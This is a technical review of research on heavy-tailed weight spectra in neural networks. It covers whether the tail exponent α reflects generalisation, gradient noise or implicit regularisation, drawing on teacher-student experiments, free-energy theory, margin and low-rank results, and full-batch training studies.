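The teacher–student experiments without gradient noise use one teacher direction, one output and unstructured inputs, so they lack the structure needed for weights to inherit a heavy tail from the data or the task. A quadratic network with such a teacher would end up with at most one eigenvalue outside its bulk, however many examples it had. In a linear network with one output, the rank bound rules out a tail that appears so quickly. The high-temperature model doesn't describe individual steps, so it can't be used to predict when a tail should appear.

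Chance patterns in the data do not produce a power law either, because the eigenvalues of the inputs' sample covariance matrix span a wide range but their distribution has sharp edges. The student's random initial output is also an unlikely source, because Kothapalli and colleagues still saw a tail when small second-layer weights kept that output close to zero.

The tails in those experiments must therefore come from the way large steps act on a nonlinear network. The tails in the final weights of large models may have a different origin, because these models are trained on rich data for many steps, usually with weight decay.

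One way to tell inherited tails from those caused by large steps would be to repeat the noise-free experiments with teachers whose strengths follow i^(−γ), for several values of γ. A tail inherited from the teacher should follow α = 1 + 1/γ, at least when weight decay is weak and there is enough data. A tail caused by large steps should depend more on the step size than on γ.

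## Do heavier tails go with better generalisation when there is no noise?

In noise-free training, a larger step size can both lower the test error and make the tail heavier, but only up to a point. The heavier tail probably doesn't cause the lower error, because networks with almost the same tail exponent can have very different test errors, and much of the improvement can come with a single spike, before a tail has formed.

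### The claim about trained models

In 2021, Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney reported that they could predict trends in the test accuracy of publicly available networks from their weights alone. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that this worked well for image models when the models compared were related. One of the successful measures was α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which depends on the size of the weights as well as the shape of the tail.

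Nobody claims that α should be as small as possible. Kothapalli and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 4 for well-trained networks. Martin and Hinrichs report an α between 2 and 6 in 80–90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks. They rarely find values below 2 in the best open models.

These are comparisons between finished models that differ in many ways. In noise-free experiments, researchers can change the step size and keep everything else the same.

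### Test error after ten steps

Kothapalli and colleagues also measured test error in their ten-step runs with 8,000 examples, using the same nine step sizes as in their one-step runs.

With Adam, raising the step size from 0.01 to 1 lowered both the test error and the Hill exponent, which stayed between 2 and 2.5. Above a step size of 100, the exponent fell below 1.8, but these very heavy tails did not go with better predictions. With plain gradient descent, the test error and the exponent both fell once the step size reached 1000.

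The result with Adam seems to support the claim about trained models, but the same estimator gives about 2.45 for the untrained matrix, so part of this range comes from networks whose spectra have hardly changed.

The result also depends on the teacher. With the teacher's original log(1 + exp) function, an exponent of about 2 went with good predictions. When Kothapalli and colleagues replaced that function with tanh, which the student also uses, the same exponent went with worse predictions for Adam step sizes of 0.1 and above.

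### What the student is able to learn

The tanh teacher is probably the fairer test, because the student can't represent most of the original teacher. The student has no bias terms, and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), so reversing the sign of an input always reverses the sign of the output. With z = β·x, we can write the original teacher as

log(1 + exp(z)) = z/2 + log(2 cosh(z/2)).

The second term is the same for z and −z, so the student cannot learn any of it. Its mean square is about 0.67, and the label noise adds 0.09. The expected test error therefore can't fall below about 0.76, whatever the weights are.

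Kothapalli and colleagues report a test error of about 0.85 in this set-up. A network that always outputs zero would score about 1.01, so the possible range is narrow. Always guessing the average label would score 0.36, but the student can't output a constant.

The part the student can learn, z/2, is linear. We estimate that ordinary linear regression on 8,000 examples, also without a constant term, would score about 0.87. We therefore can't tell from the main experiment whether heavy tails help a network learn nonlinear functions.

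With the tanh teacher, the student can in principle learn everything except the label noise. Its test error was about 0.2, compared with 0.48 for a network that always outputs zero. In this experiment, an exponent near 2 went with worse predictions.

### Similar spectra with different test errors

Other variations by Kothapalli and colleagues show that the spectrum and the test error are only loosely connected. In the simplest, lowering the ridge penalty in the refit of the second layer from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the test error but widened the gap between training and test error. The refit doesn't change W, so the two networks had exactly the same weight spectrum.

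They also raised the standard deviation of the label noise from 0.3 to 0.7. The test error necessarily rose, but the histogram of eigenvalues looked the same.

The amount of data had a clearer effect. At an Adam step size of 1, the network trained on 2,000 examples overfitted, while the one trained on 8,000 did much better on new data. The overfitted network had the slightly heavier tail, with an exponent of 1.8 compared with 1.9, so a heavier tail did not go with a lower test error here.

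With Adam, rescaling W after every step gave both heavy tails and good predictions at step sizes up to 100, compared with about 1 without rescaling. Between 10 and 100, the rescaled networks also had lower exponents. Rescaling probably helps by keeping the hidden units out of the flat part of tanh. The exponent doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so it can't be used to tell whether the units are in that flat part.

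### Step size as a common cause

A larger step size moves the weights further, which can help the network find the teacher's direction and also reshapes the bulk of the spectrum. The tail exponent and the test error can therefore fall together even if the tail has no effect on the predictions.

The one-step experiments support this explanation. After a single Adam step, test error improved over the same range of step sizes, and the typical spectrum had a spike but no heavy tail.

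The four training runs by Wang and colleagues show something similar, although most of them used minibatches. The network with a single spike in its spectrum achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in test error that the heavy-tailed network made over the one with an unchanged bulk. The heavy-tailed network did best, but it also used a different optimiser.

Liu found no steady relationship between tail heaviness and test error in the teacher–student runs. After refitting the second layer, Liu grouped the networks by Hill exponent, and test error did not fall consistently as the tails got heavier. The student could again learn only the linear part of this teacher.

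Liu's small full-batch experiment on images of handwritten digits, with two runs per setting, does not have this limitation.

| Step size | Convolutional network: Hill exponent | Convolutional network: test accuracy | Fully connected network: Hill exponent | Fully connected network: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 6.7 | 91.7% | 4.1 | 91.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 94.9% |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 95.4% | 2.8 | 95.1% |
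| 0.1 | 2.5 | 93.7% | 2.5 | 95.3% |

Accuracy rose most when the step size increased from 0.003 to 0.01, and neither network passed Liu's test for a heavy tail at either size. The networks trained with the smallest step sizes had probably not finished learning after 40 steps. The fully connected network passed the test at 0.03 and 0.1, with almost no further gain in accuracy. The convolutional network passed only at 0.1, where its accuracy was lower than at 0.03. The whole dataset has only 1,797 images, so differences of a percentage point or so mean little.

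A direct test would change the tail without changing the training. One could take a trained matrix, keep its singular vectors, shrink the singular values in the tail to their size at initialisation, and refit the second layer. If the test error stayed the same, the tail's heaviness would not matter for generalisation. Neither Kothapalli and colleagues nor Liu reports such a test.

### Heavy tails that do not help

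A network can have a heavy-tailed spectrum before training. Wang and colleagues produced one by drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Such a network has learned nothing, so a heavy tail can't be sufficient for good generalisation.

The one SGD run that ended with a heavy tail is another counterexample, with a test R² of −0.48. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the test error to the variance of the labels, so always guessing the average label gives an R² of 0. This network's error was 48% larger than the error from guessing the average. The run had minibatch noise, but it still shows that training can produce a heavy tail that is no use for prediction.

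According to Wang and colleagues, generalisation depends on whether the eigenvectors in the tail line up with the directions that the teacher uses. The exponent contains no information about this alignment. Randomly rotating the input side of a trained weight matrix leaves its eigenvalues, and therefore the exponent, unchanged, but its eigenvectors no longer point towards the teacher's directions.

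They tested this idea in their experiment with five teacher directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. They measured the principal angles between the five-dimensional space that these directions span and the space spanned by the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW. Principal angles are zero where two spaces share a direction and 90° where they are perpendicular. For a random set of 100 eigenvectors, the angles would be around 72°.

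| Optimiser | Spectrum after training | Test error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | Bulk unchanged | 0.339 | −0.71 |
| SGD | Bulk and one spike | 0.108 | 0.45 |
| Adam | Heavy-tailed | 0.087 | 0.56 |

The angles became much smaller with Adam than with the other two optimisers, so the top directions of the heavy-tailed spectrum had aligned with the teacher's. This is the best example in these studies of a useful heavy tail, but only the gradient descent run was free of gradient noise.

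Even in this case, most of the tail has no obvious use. The teacher depends on only a five-dimensional space, so within the span of the top 100 eigenvectors, at least 95 dimensions are perpendicular to everything the teacher depends on.

In another Adam run with a five-direction teacher, the spectrum had five large spikes as well as a heavy-tailed bulk. The test error was low, at 0.017, with an R² of 0.92. The eigenvectors of the spikes lined up closely with the teacher's directions, so the learned directions were in the spikes, and the rest of the tail may have been a by-product of training.

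### A free energy computed from the last layer

If tails can be useless, we need another explanation of why spectra predict the quality of trained models. Wilson and colleagues offer one based on the marginal likelihood, a quantity from Bayesian statistics. This is the probability of the training labels given the features that reach the last layer, averaged over a Gaussian prior on the last-layer weights. The free energy is minus its logarithm, so a lower free energy is better.

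Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the last layer has the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly. They also assume that the features vary along only as many directions as there are outputs. The last-layer weights W then determine everything that differs between models trained on the same data, and the free energy becomes

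F(W) = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ),

where m is the number of outputs and λ is the inverse variance of the prior. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant is their product. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

If we choose the λ that minimises F for a given network, the formula simplifies to

F = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean).

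The last term is about 0.08 for the eigenvalues 5, 10 and 20, and about 0.65 for 1, 10 and 100. A more uneven spectrum therefore has a higher free energy, which is the opposite of what we might expect from a theory of why heavy tails are good.

Wilson and colleagues do derive an optimal "heaviness". They assume that the spectrum follows the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model and define the heaviness as h = κ/β, where β sets how quickly the exponential part of the tail falls. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the best value is

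h* = 2γ/λ,

where γ is the ratio of columns to rows. But in their model the average eigenvalue is h/(2γ), so h measures the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight makes h four times as large and leaves α unchanged.

Once h is optimal, the free energy falls as κ rises. This also does not favour heavy tails, because a larger κ makes the spectrum narrower relative to its mean. Wilson and colleagues' formulas for the first two moments imply that the mean squared eigenvalue divided by the square of the mean is 1 + γ + 2γ/κ. They note that the free energy is lowest for the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur distribution. They add that a random matrix generally won't fit a complex training set, so among networks that do fit it, the theory favours the one whose spectrum is closest to Marchenko–Pastur.

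### How well the free energy predicts test performance

For image models trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between free energy and test accuracy was −0.71. Wilson and colleagues used the best λ for each model, so more accurate models tended to have more even last-layer spectra. Free energy did much better than the usual tail measures in this comparison. Both free energy and the usual measures failed for vision transformers and for networks that used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the last layer.

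In two families of open language models, the rank correlations were −0.66 across six sizes of Pythia and −0.77 across six sizes of Qwen3.5. With only six models, chance would produce correlations at least this strong about 17% and 10% of the time, respectively. Larger models also tend to be more accurate, and the version of the formula used for Pythia cannot be used to directly compare last layers with different input widths.

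Wilson and colleagues also tracked the free energy while training two ResNet50 image models. Its correlation with test loss was 0.93 in one and 0.98 in the other, and test error was lowest when h reached its optimal value. However, they set λ using the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error, which makes h optimal at that epoch almost by definition. When they chose λ separately at each epoch, without using test results, the correlation was very poor.

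For two Pythia models, both ways of choosing λ worked, and the correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. These results are better evidence, but any two quantities that fall steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

The theory predicts almost nothing about a tail that appears after ten noise-free steps. The teacher–student network has one output, so its last layer has only one eigenvalue and the two means are equal. With the best λ, every such network therefore has the same free energy. The theory also requires the network to fit its training labels exactly, which this one has not done.

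Wilson and colleagues also apply the formula to earlier layers, with a looser justification, and report that it works once the training loss has levelled off. But it gives the wrong answer for the student's first layer. A spike that doubles the average eigenvalue and leaves the others unchanged raises F by about 0.35, so the formula would rate the network as worse just as it starts to learn the teacher's direction.

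### The α = 2 criterion

Martin and Hinrichs make a more specific prediction using a theory they call semi-empirical, because it combines a formula from statistical physics with the measured spectrum of each layer. In this theory, a layer is ideal when a power law with α = 2 fits the tail of its spectrum well. By "ideal" they mean that the layer has converged and captured as much information as possible from the data without overfitting. They interpret α below 2 as a sign that the layer may be slightly overfitted.

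An exact power law has a finite average only if α is greater than 2. If α is below 2, the few largest eigenvalues make up much of the sum of all the eigenvalues, however large the matrix is.

Martin and Hinrichs add a second condition, that the logarithms of the eigenvalues in the tail sum to zero. This means the eigenvalues multiply to 1, as 4, 1 and 0.25 do. Unlike α, this product changes when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, so whether a matrix meets the condition depends on how one normalises it. They report that the two conditions agree well in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained ones.

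They describe α = 2 as a property of all well-trained networks, whatever the data, architecture or training procedure. If so, gradient noise should make no difference, and a network that reaches α = 2 after ten noise-free steps should have a nearly ideal first layer. That would be strange, since Kothapalli and colleagues note that heavy tails can appear long before the training loss is low.

Their results only partly fit the criterion. With the original teacher and an Adam step size of 1, the network with an exponent of 1.9 predicted well and the one with 1.8 overfitted, although a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence. The results with the tanh teacher count more clearly against the criterion, because an exponent of about 2 went with worse predictions.

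This is not a strict test, because Martin and Hinrichs choose the cut-off with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov fit, while these exponents come from the Hill estimator with the median as cut-off. Kothapalli and colleagues also did not check the second condition, which could still distinguish the networks with α ≈ 2 that predict well from those that do not.

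## What does this imply for implicit regularisation?

Researchers have proved that training without gradient noise can favour some solutions over others in several ways. None of these results predicts a heavy-tailed spectrum unless the task already contains one. A heavy tail is therefore weak evidence of implicit regularisation and no evidence that noise caused it.

Training can be biased towards certain solutions without gradient noise and without producing a heavy-tailed spectrum. In very wide networks, for example, small full-batch steps lead to a solution close to the starting weights, although many distant solutions fit the data equally well. These steps leave the bulk of the spectrum where it was. Discussions of heavy tails often treat three claims as one: that training has such a bias, that gradient noise causes it, and that a heavy-tailed spectrum indicates it.

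### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Martin and Mahoney start from a comparison with ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation. Ridge regression multiplies the fitted coefficient along each direction of the data by λ/(λ + c), where λ is the strength of that direction and c is the penalty. Coefficients barely change along directions much stronger than c and shrink almost to zero along much weaker ones, so c separates signal from noise. In a spectrum with a bulk and a few spikes, the edge of the bulk separates them similarly. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no such edge, and Martin and Mahoney regard it as a new kind of regularisation, which they call heavy-tailed self-regularisation.

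A layer's weights could in principle take any values, but Martin and Mahoney propose that training ends only in strongly correlated, heavy-tailed matrices, so the network can reach far fewer functions than its size suggests. This would explain why classical theory, which allows for every function the network could represent, is too pessimistic about large networks. A later form of the idea, which Hodgkinson and colleagues discuss as heavy-tailed mechanistic universality, also covers matrices of first and second derivatives.

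Some of the evidence comes from the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. When Martin and Mahoney trained a small image network, its stable rank fell as accuracy rose, and both levelled off at about the same time. Adding dropout or a penalty on large weights, two established regularisers, made the stable rank fall further. Regularisation can therefore change the spectrum. But other things can change it in the same way, and Kothapalli and colleagues showed that even the heavy tail can come from a few large full-batch steps.

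Their result undermines two common readings of a heavy tail, that noise has regularised the network and that training is nearly complete. Several theoretical papers bound a network's error on new data using the tail exponent of the training noise, but these bounds do not apply to a run without noise, whatever its spectrum. Ten steps can be enough to produce a tail, so it is unsafe to take one as a sign that training is nearly complete.

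Kothapalli and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether good generalisation requires heavy tails. The result does not show that the tails in fully trained models are meaningless.

### Large margins

The best-developed theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to reach without minibatch noise covers classification. Many networks without bias terms are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights reduces the loss further without changing any decision. The weights then keep growing, and their direction determines the network's decisions.

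Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved in *Flavors of Margin* that this direction depends on the optimiser. They studied steepest descent, a family of methods that each take the best step of a given length but use different norms to measure length. Plain gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm, and sign descent uses the largest absolute weight. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, uses the sum of the absolute weights.

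Let θ stand for all the weights. The margin is

min over examples of y·f(x) / ‖θ‖^L,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and ‖θ‖ is the optimiser's own norm. Tsilivis and colleagues showed that a smoothed version of the margin never decreases once the loss is small enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. They also showed that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin. It may not be the best direction, since other points can satisfy the same conditions.

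For example, suppose a linear classifier w·x is trained on the single example x = (2, 1) with label +1. Starting from w = 0, the three optimisers move w in different directions. The table shows the weights from each, scaled so that the output is 1.

| Optimiser | What it keeps small | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (0.40, 0.20) |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight | (0.33, 0.33) |
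| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0.50, 0) |

None of these norms determines a weight spectrum. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean norm, largest absolute entry and sum of absolute entries. But the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 4 and 0 for the first, and 2 and 2 for the second. A preference for small norms is therefore compatible with both a concentrated spectrum and a flat one, and which one results depends on the data.

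Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices instead of individual entries, comes closer to acting on the spectrum. In its simplest form, it keeps the largest singular value small, which, if anything, makes a long tail less likely.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and a homogeneous network, so it does not cover the tanh student or its large steps. It also describes only training after the network has fitted its training data. Tsilivis and colleagues found that this late phase mattered little for test accuracy in their full-batch experiments with a sparse teacher. Runs that switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent after reaching perfect training accuracy improved only slightly, and far less than runs that used coordinate descent throughout. The advantage of using coordinate descent throughout therefore arose earlier in training, which is also when large steps reshape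 the spectrum.

### Low rank

Gradient descent can also prefer solutions of low rank, at least in matrix factorisation. This is the problem of writing a target matrix as a product BA, or equivalently of training a linear network with two layers. Suppose the target has strength m in some direction, and let u and v be the two layers' weights along it. The loss is ½(uv − m)². If u and v start equal and the directions do not interact, gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, changes the product s = uv at the rate

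ds/dt = 2s(m − s).

While s is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2mt), so strong directions grow much faster than weak ones. If two directions have strengths 4 and 1 and both products start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches 3.90 by time 1.5 and the weaker one only 0.02. Stopping training there gives an almost rank-one matrix. The effect depends on small starting weights, since a large random starting matrix would add its own bulk to the spectrum.

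As with a quadratic network, the learned spectrum has a heavy tail only if the strengths of the target's components follow a power law. In that case, the largest values in the tail appear first.

Low-rank and heavy-tailed spectra are easy to confuse because in both, a few eigenvalues make up a larger share of the total than in a random matrix. The table compares four spectra, each with 1,000 eigenvalues that add up to 1,500, as in the untrained student layer.

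| Spectrum | Largest eigenvalue | Share of total in top 10 | Share of total in top 100 | Stable rank | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchenko–Pastur bulk | 4.95 | 3% | 27% | 303 | 1,000 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 24 | 8% | 30% | 62 | 1,000 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 200 | 39% | 69% | 7.5 | 1,000 |
| Ten equal eigenvalues | 150 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The stable rank can't distinguish low rank from a power law in the last two cases. It depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue, and it is lower for the power law with α = 2 than for the matrix of rank ten. But keeping only ten directions preserves all of the low-rank matrix and discards 61% of the power law's eigenvalue sum. A preference for low rank should remove the many small contributions that a power law retains.

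Martin and Mahoney also distinguish heavy tails from rank collapse, which they regard as over-regularisation. In their heavy-tailed phase, weight matrices keep essentially full rank.

A few strong directions don't prove a useful preference either, because SGD can also create the uninformative spikes that Demir and Doğan found.

### Flat minima

Gradient descent with step size η is stable at a minimum only if the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss there, is below 2/η. Larger steps therefore prevent gradient descent from staying in sharper minima, even without minibatch noise.

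Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) review experiments on this effect in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. In full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit. The loss then jumps, recovers and continues to fall unevenly, while sharpness stays near the limit. They also review experiments showing that step sizes close to the limit can lead training to flatter minima.

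They also describe a second effect of finite steps. Gradient descent with step size η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the full-batch gradient. The added term is zero at every minimum, so it affects the route that training takes and, through the route, where training ends.

Large steps limit the sharpness of the loss, which in turn constrains the weights. For a linear network with loss ½‖BA − T‖_F², where T is the target matrix, the sharpness at an exact fit is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA plus the largest eigenvalue of BᵀB. Limiting sharpness therefore caps the top of each layer's spectrum. This cap makes an extremely long tail harder to sustain, but it does not favour any particular shape below it.

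Large steps may thus lead to both flat minima and heavy tails, without either effect explaining the other. Some of the heavy tails that appeared without minibatch noise did so at step sizes estimated to be too large for convergence, so training may not have been near any minimum.

### The same function with many spectra

A more basic objection is the one raised at the outset, that two linear layers can compute the same function with almost any spectrum, because for every invertible matrix S

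(BS⁻¹)(SA) = BA.

Liu uses this identity to argue that formulas for the loss of a linear network cannot predict when a heavy tail will appear. For example, let the product be diag(4, 1). All three networks below compute it exactly. The second and third come from the first by choosing S = diag(0.5, 1) and S = diag(5, 1).

| First layer A | Second layer B | Eigenvalues of AᵀA | Eigenvalues of BᵀB | Sharpness | Step size must be below |
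|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 1 and 1 | 16 and 1 | 17 | 0.12 |
| diag(10, 1) | diag(0.4, 1) | 100 and 1 | 1 and 0.16 | 101 | 0.02 |

The first layer's spectrum can be flat or very uneven without affecting any prediction. Two eigenvalues are too few for a tail, but the same construction works for matrices of any size. If the first layer is a square invertible matrix A, and C is another such matrix with a power-law spectrum, S = CA⁻¹ turns the first layer into C.

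Sharpness has the same weakness as α, since in the table it also varies more than twelvefold between networks with identical predictions. Wilson and colleagues note that others have criticised the idea of flat minima, and this kind of rescaling is a well-known reason.

How far the argument extends to nonlinear networks depends on the activation function. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, we can multiply the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number without changing the network's output. We can choose this number separately for each unit, which is enough to give a layer's spectrum a heavy tail.

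With tanh, the only such changes, apart from those involving redundant units, are reordering the units and flipping the signs of all the weights entering and leaving a unit. Neither changes WᵀW, so the exact argument does not apply to the tanh student, but a looser one does. The student's first layer has 1.5 million weights and is fitted to only 2,000 training labels, so many different matrices can give the same predictions on the training set, although their predictions on new inputs will differ.

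### When the optimiser fixes the spectrum

A natural reply is that the optimiser constrains S. The networks in the table have the same predictions and loss but different stability limits, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 could stay at the first network's minimum but not at the other two. If the networks did not fit the data exactly, their next updates would also differ, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

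Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, made this reply precise for gradient flow. They proved that when there is no activation function between two layers, training never changes the matrix

AAᵀ − BᵀB.

To see why, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. Gradient flow moves A at the rate −BᵀG and B at the rate −GAᵀ. Both AAᵀ and BᵀB then change at the rate −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB), so AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant.

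If both layers start very small, the difference starts close to zero and stays there, and the layers are called balanced. For exactly balanced layers,

(BA)ᵀ(BA) = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)A = (AᵀA)².

The eigenvalues of AᵀA are therefore the singular values of the product. In the example, only the first network meets this condition, and its eigenvalues of 4 and 1 match the product's singular values. A heavy tail in a balanced layer does reflect the function that the network has learned.

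Du and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks. For each hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor doesn't change the network's output, and the preserved difference determines that factor.

The reply is weaker if the weights start large, because gradient flow preserves the initial imbalance too. Large steps also weaken it, because each step of size η leaves an error proportional to η², even though the effects proportional to η cancel. Du and colleagues showed that the layers stay nearly balanced in low-rank matrix factorisation if the step size shrinks at least slightly faster than 1/√t, where t is the step number. The squares of the step sizes then have a finite sum, which helps limit the total error.

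Other optimisers preserve different quantities. Suppose two positive weights u and v start at 3 and 1, and training raises their product to 15. Gradient flow preserves u² − v² = 8 and ends at about 4.4 and 3.4. Sign descent with tiny steps moves both weights by the same amount, so it preserves u − v = 2 and ends at 5 and 3. The choice of optimiser therefore affects the spectrum even when the final function is the same.

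None of these results applies to the noise-free teacher–student experiments, which train only one layer and take large steps. The results are more relevant to large models after long training, particularly with weight decay. If weight decay shrinks both layers at rate λ during gradient flow, the imbalance after time t is e^(−2λt) times its initial value, so the spectrum depends less and less on the initialisation. But this calculation does not hold for Adam, which is usually used to train large models.

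### Does good generalisation need noise?

Geiping and colleagues tested the claim that noise is necessary by training a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images in every step. They started with settings tuned for minibatch SGD and changed them in stages. Each full-batch row after the second includes the changes above it.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
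| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty over smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping, which limits the length of each update, closed about nine-tenths of the original gap. Full-batch training had been taking too few steps and becoming unstable, so most of the gap had little to do with a special benefit of noise. Adding one kind of simple random noise to the full-batch gradient raised accuracy only to 79%, and another kind lowered it to 61%.

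The last two percentage points are more interesting for implicit regularisation. Geiping and colleagues divided the dataset into fixed blocks and penalised the average squared length of the block gradients. This average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the block gradients. For example, if two blocks have gradients of 3 and −3, the full gradient is zero but the average square is 9. The penalty therefore favours solutions where each block's gradient is close to zero.

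Theory predicts that minibatch SGD already has approximately this preference, which is consistent with the finding that adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference. Minibatches therefore seem to create the preference, but an explicit penalty can reproduce it without noise. Full-batch training without the penalty remained slightly worse than SGD, so the experiment does not show that full-batch training has the same preference by itself.

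These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on the fixed, larger dataset. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD. With no altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and retuned SGD reached 90.07%.

This is strong evidence that good generalisation on CIFAR-10 does not require gradient noise, and similar results with four other image networks support that conclusion. Geiping and colleagues compared accuracy and the flatness of the loss, but not weight spectra. Their SGD network and their best full-batch network are almost equally accurate, so it would be useful to measure α in both. If only the SGD network had a heavy tail, that would be evidence against treating the tail as a sign of good generalisation.

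### Tools that read α

Some practical methods treat a high α as a sign that a layer needs more training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use larger step sizes for layers with a higher α. Such a method may improve accuracy whether or not the theory is right, and accuracy is the right way to judge it. But a larger step can lower α directly, so a fall in α does not confirm that the layer has learned more, and a low α is not a safe signal to stop training. A useful comparison would be a rule that equalises how far each layer has moved relative to its starting size. If that rule worked equally well, measuring the tail would be unnecessary.

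A layer's spectrum alone is an unreliable guide to pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Suppose we remove the first layer's weakest direction in each of the two uneven cases above. This discards 1% of the sum of that layer's eigenvalues in the network with first layer diag(10, 1), and 20% in the balanced network. Yet the damage to the product is the same in both, about 6% of its squared size. A pruning method that uses the spectrum should therefore also check how much the network's output changes.

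Data-free checks are the most vulnerable because they use only the weights. In a transformer, each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix, with no activation function between them, so the linear argument applies exactly. Someone could change the α of these matrices after training without changing any predictions, so a good α cannot be used to certify a model from an untrusted source.

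S probably varies much less among models that one developer trained in the same way, which may partly explain why α works best for comparing related models. For pairs of matrices like these, measuring the spectrum of their product would be safer, because no choice of S can change it.
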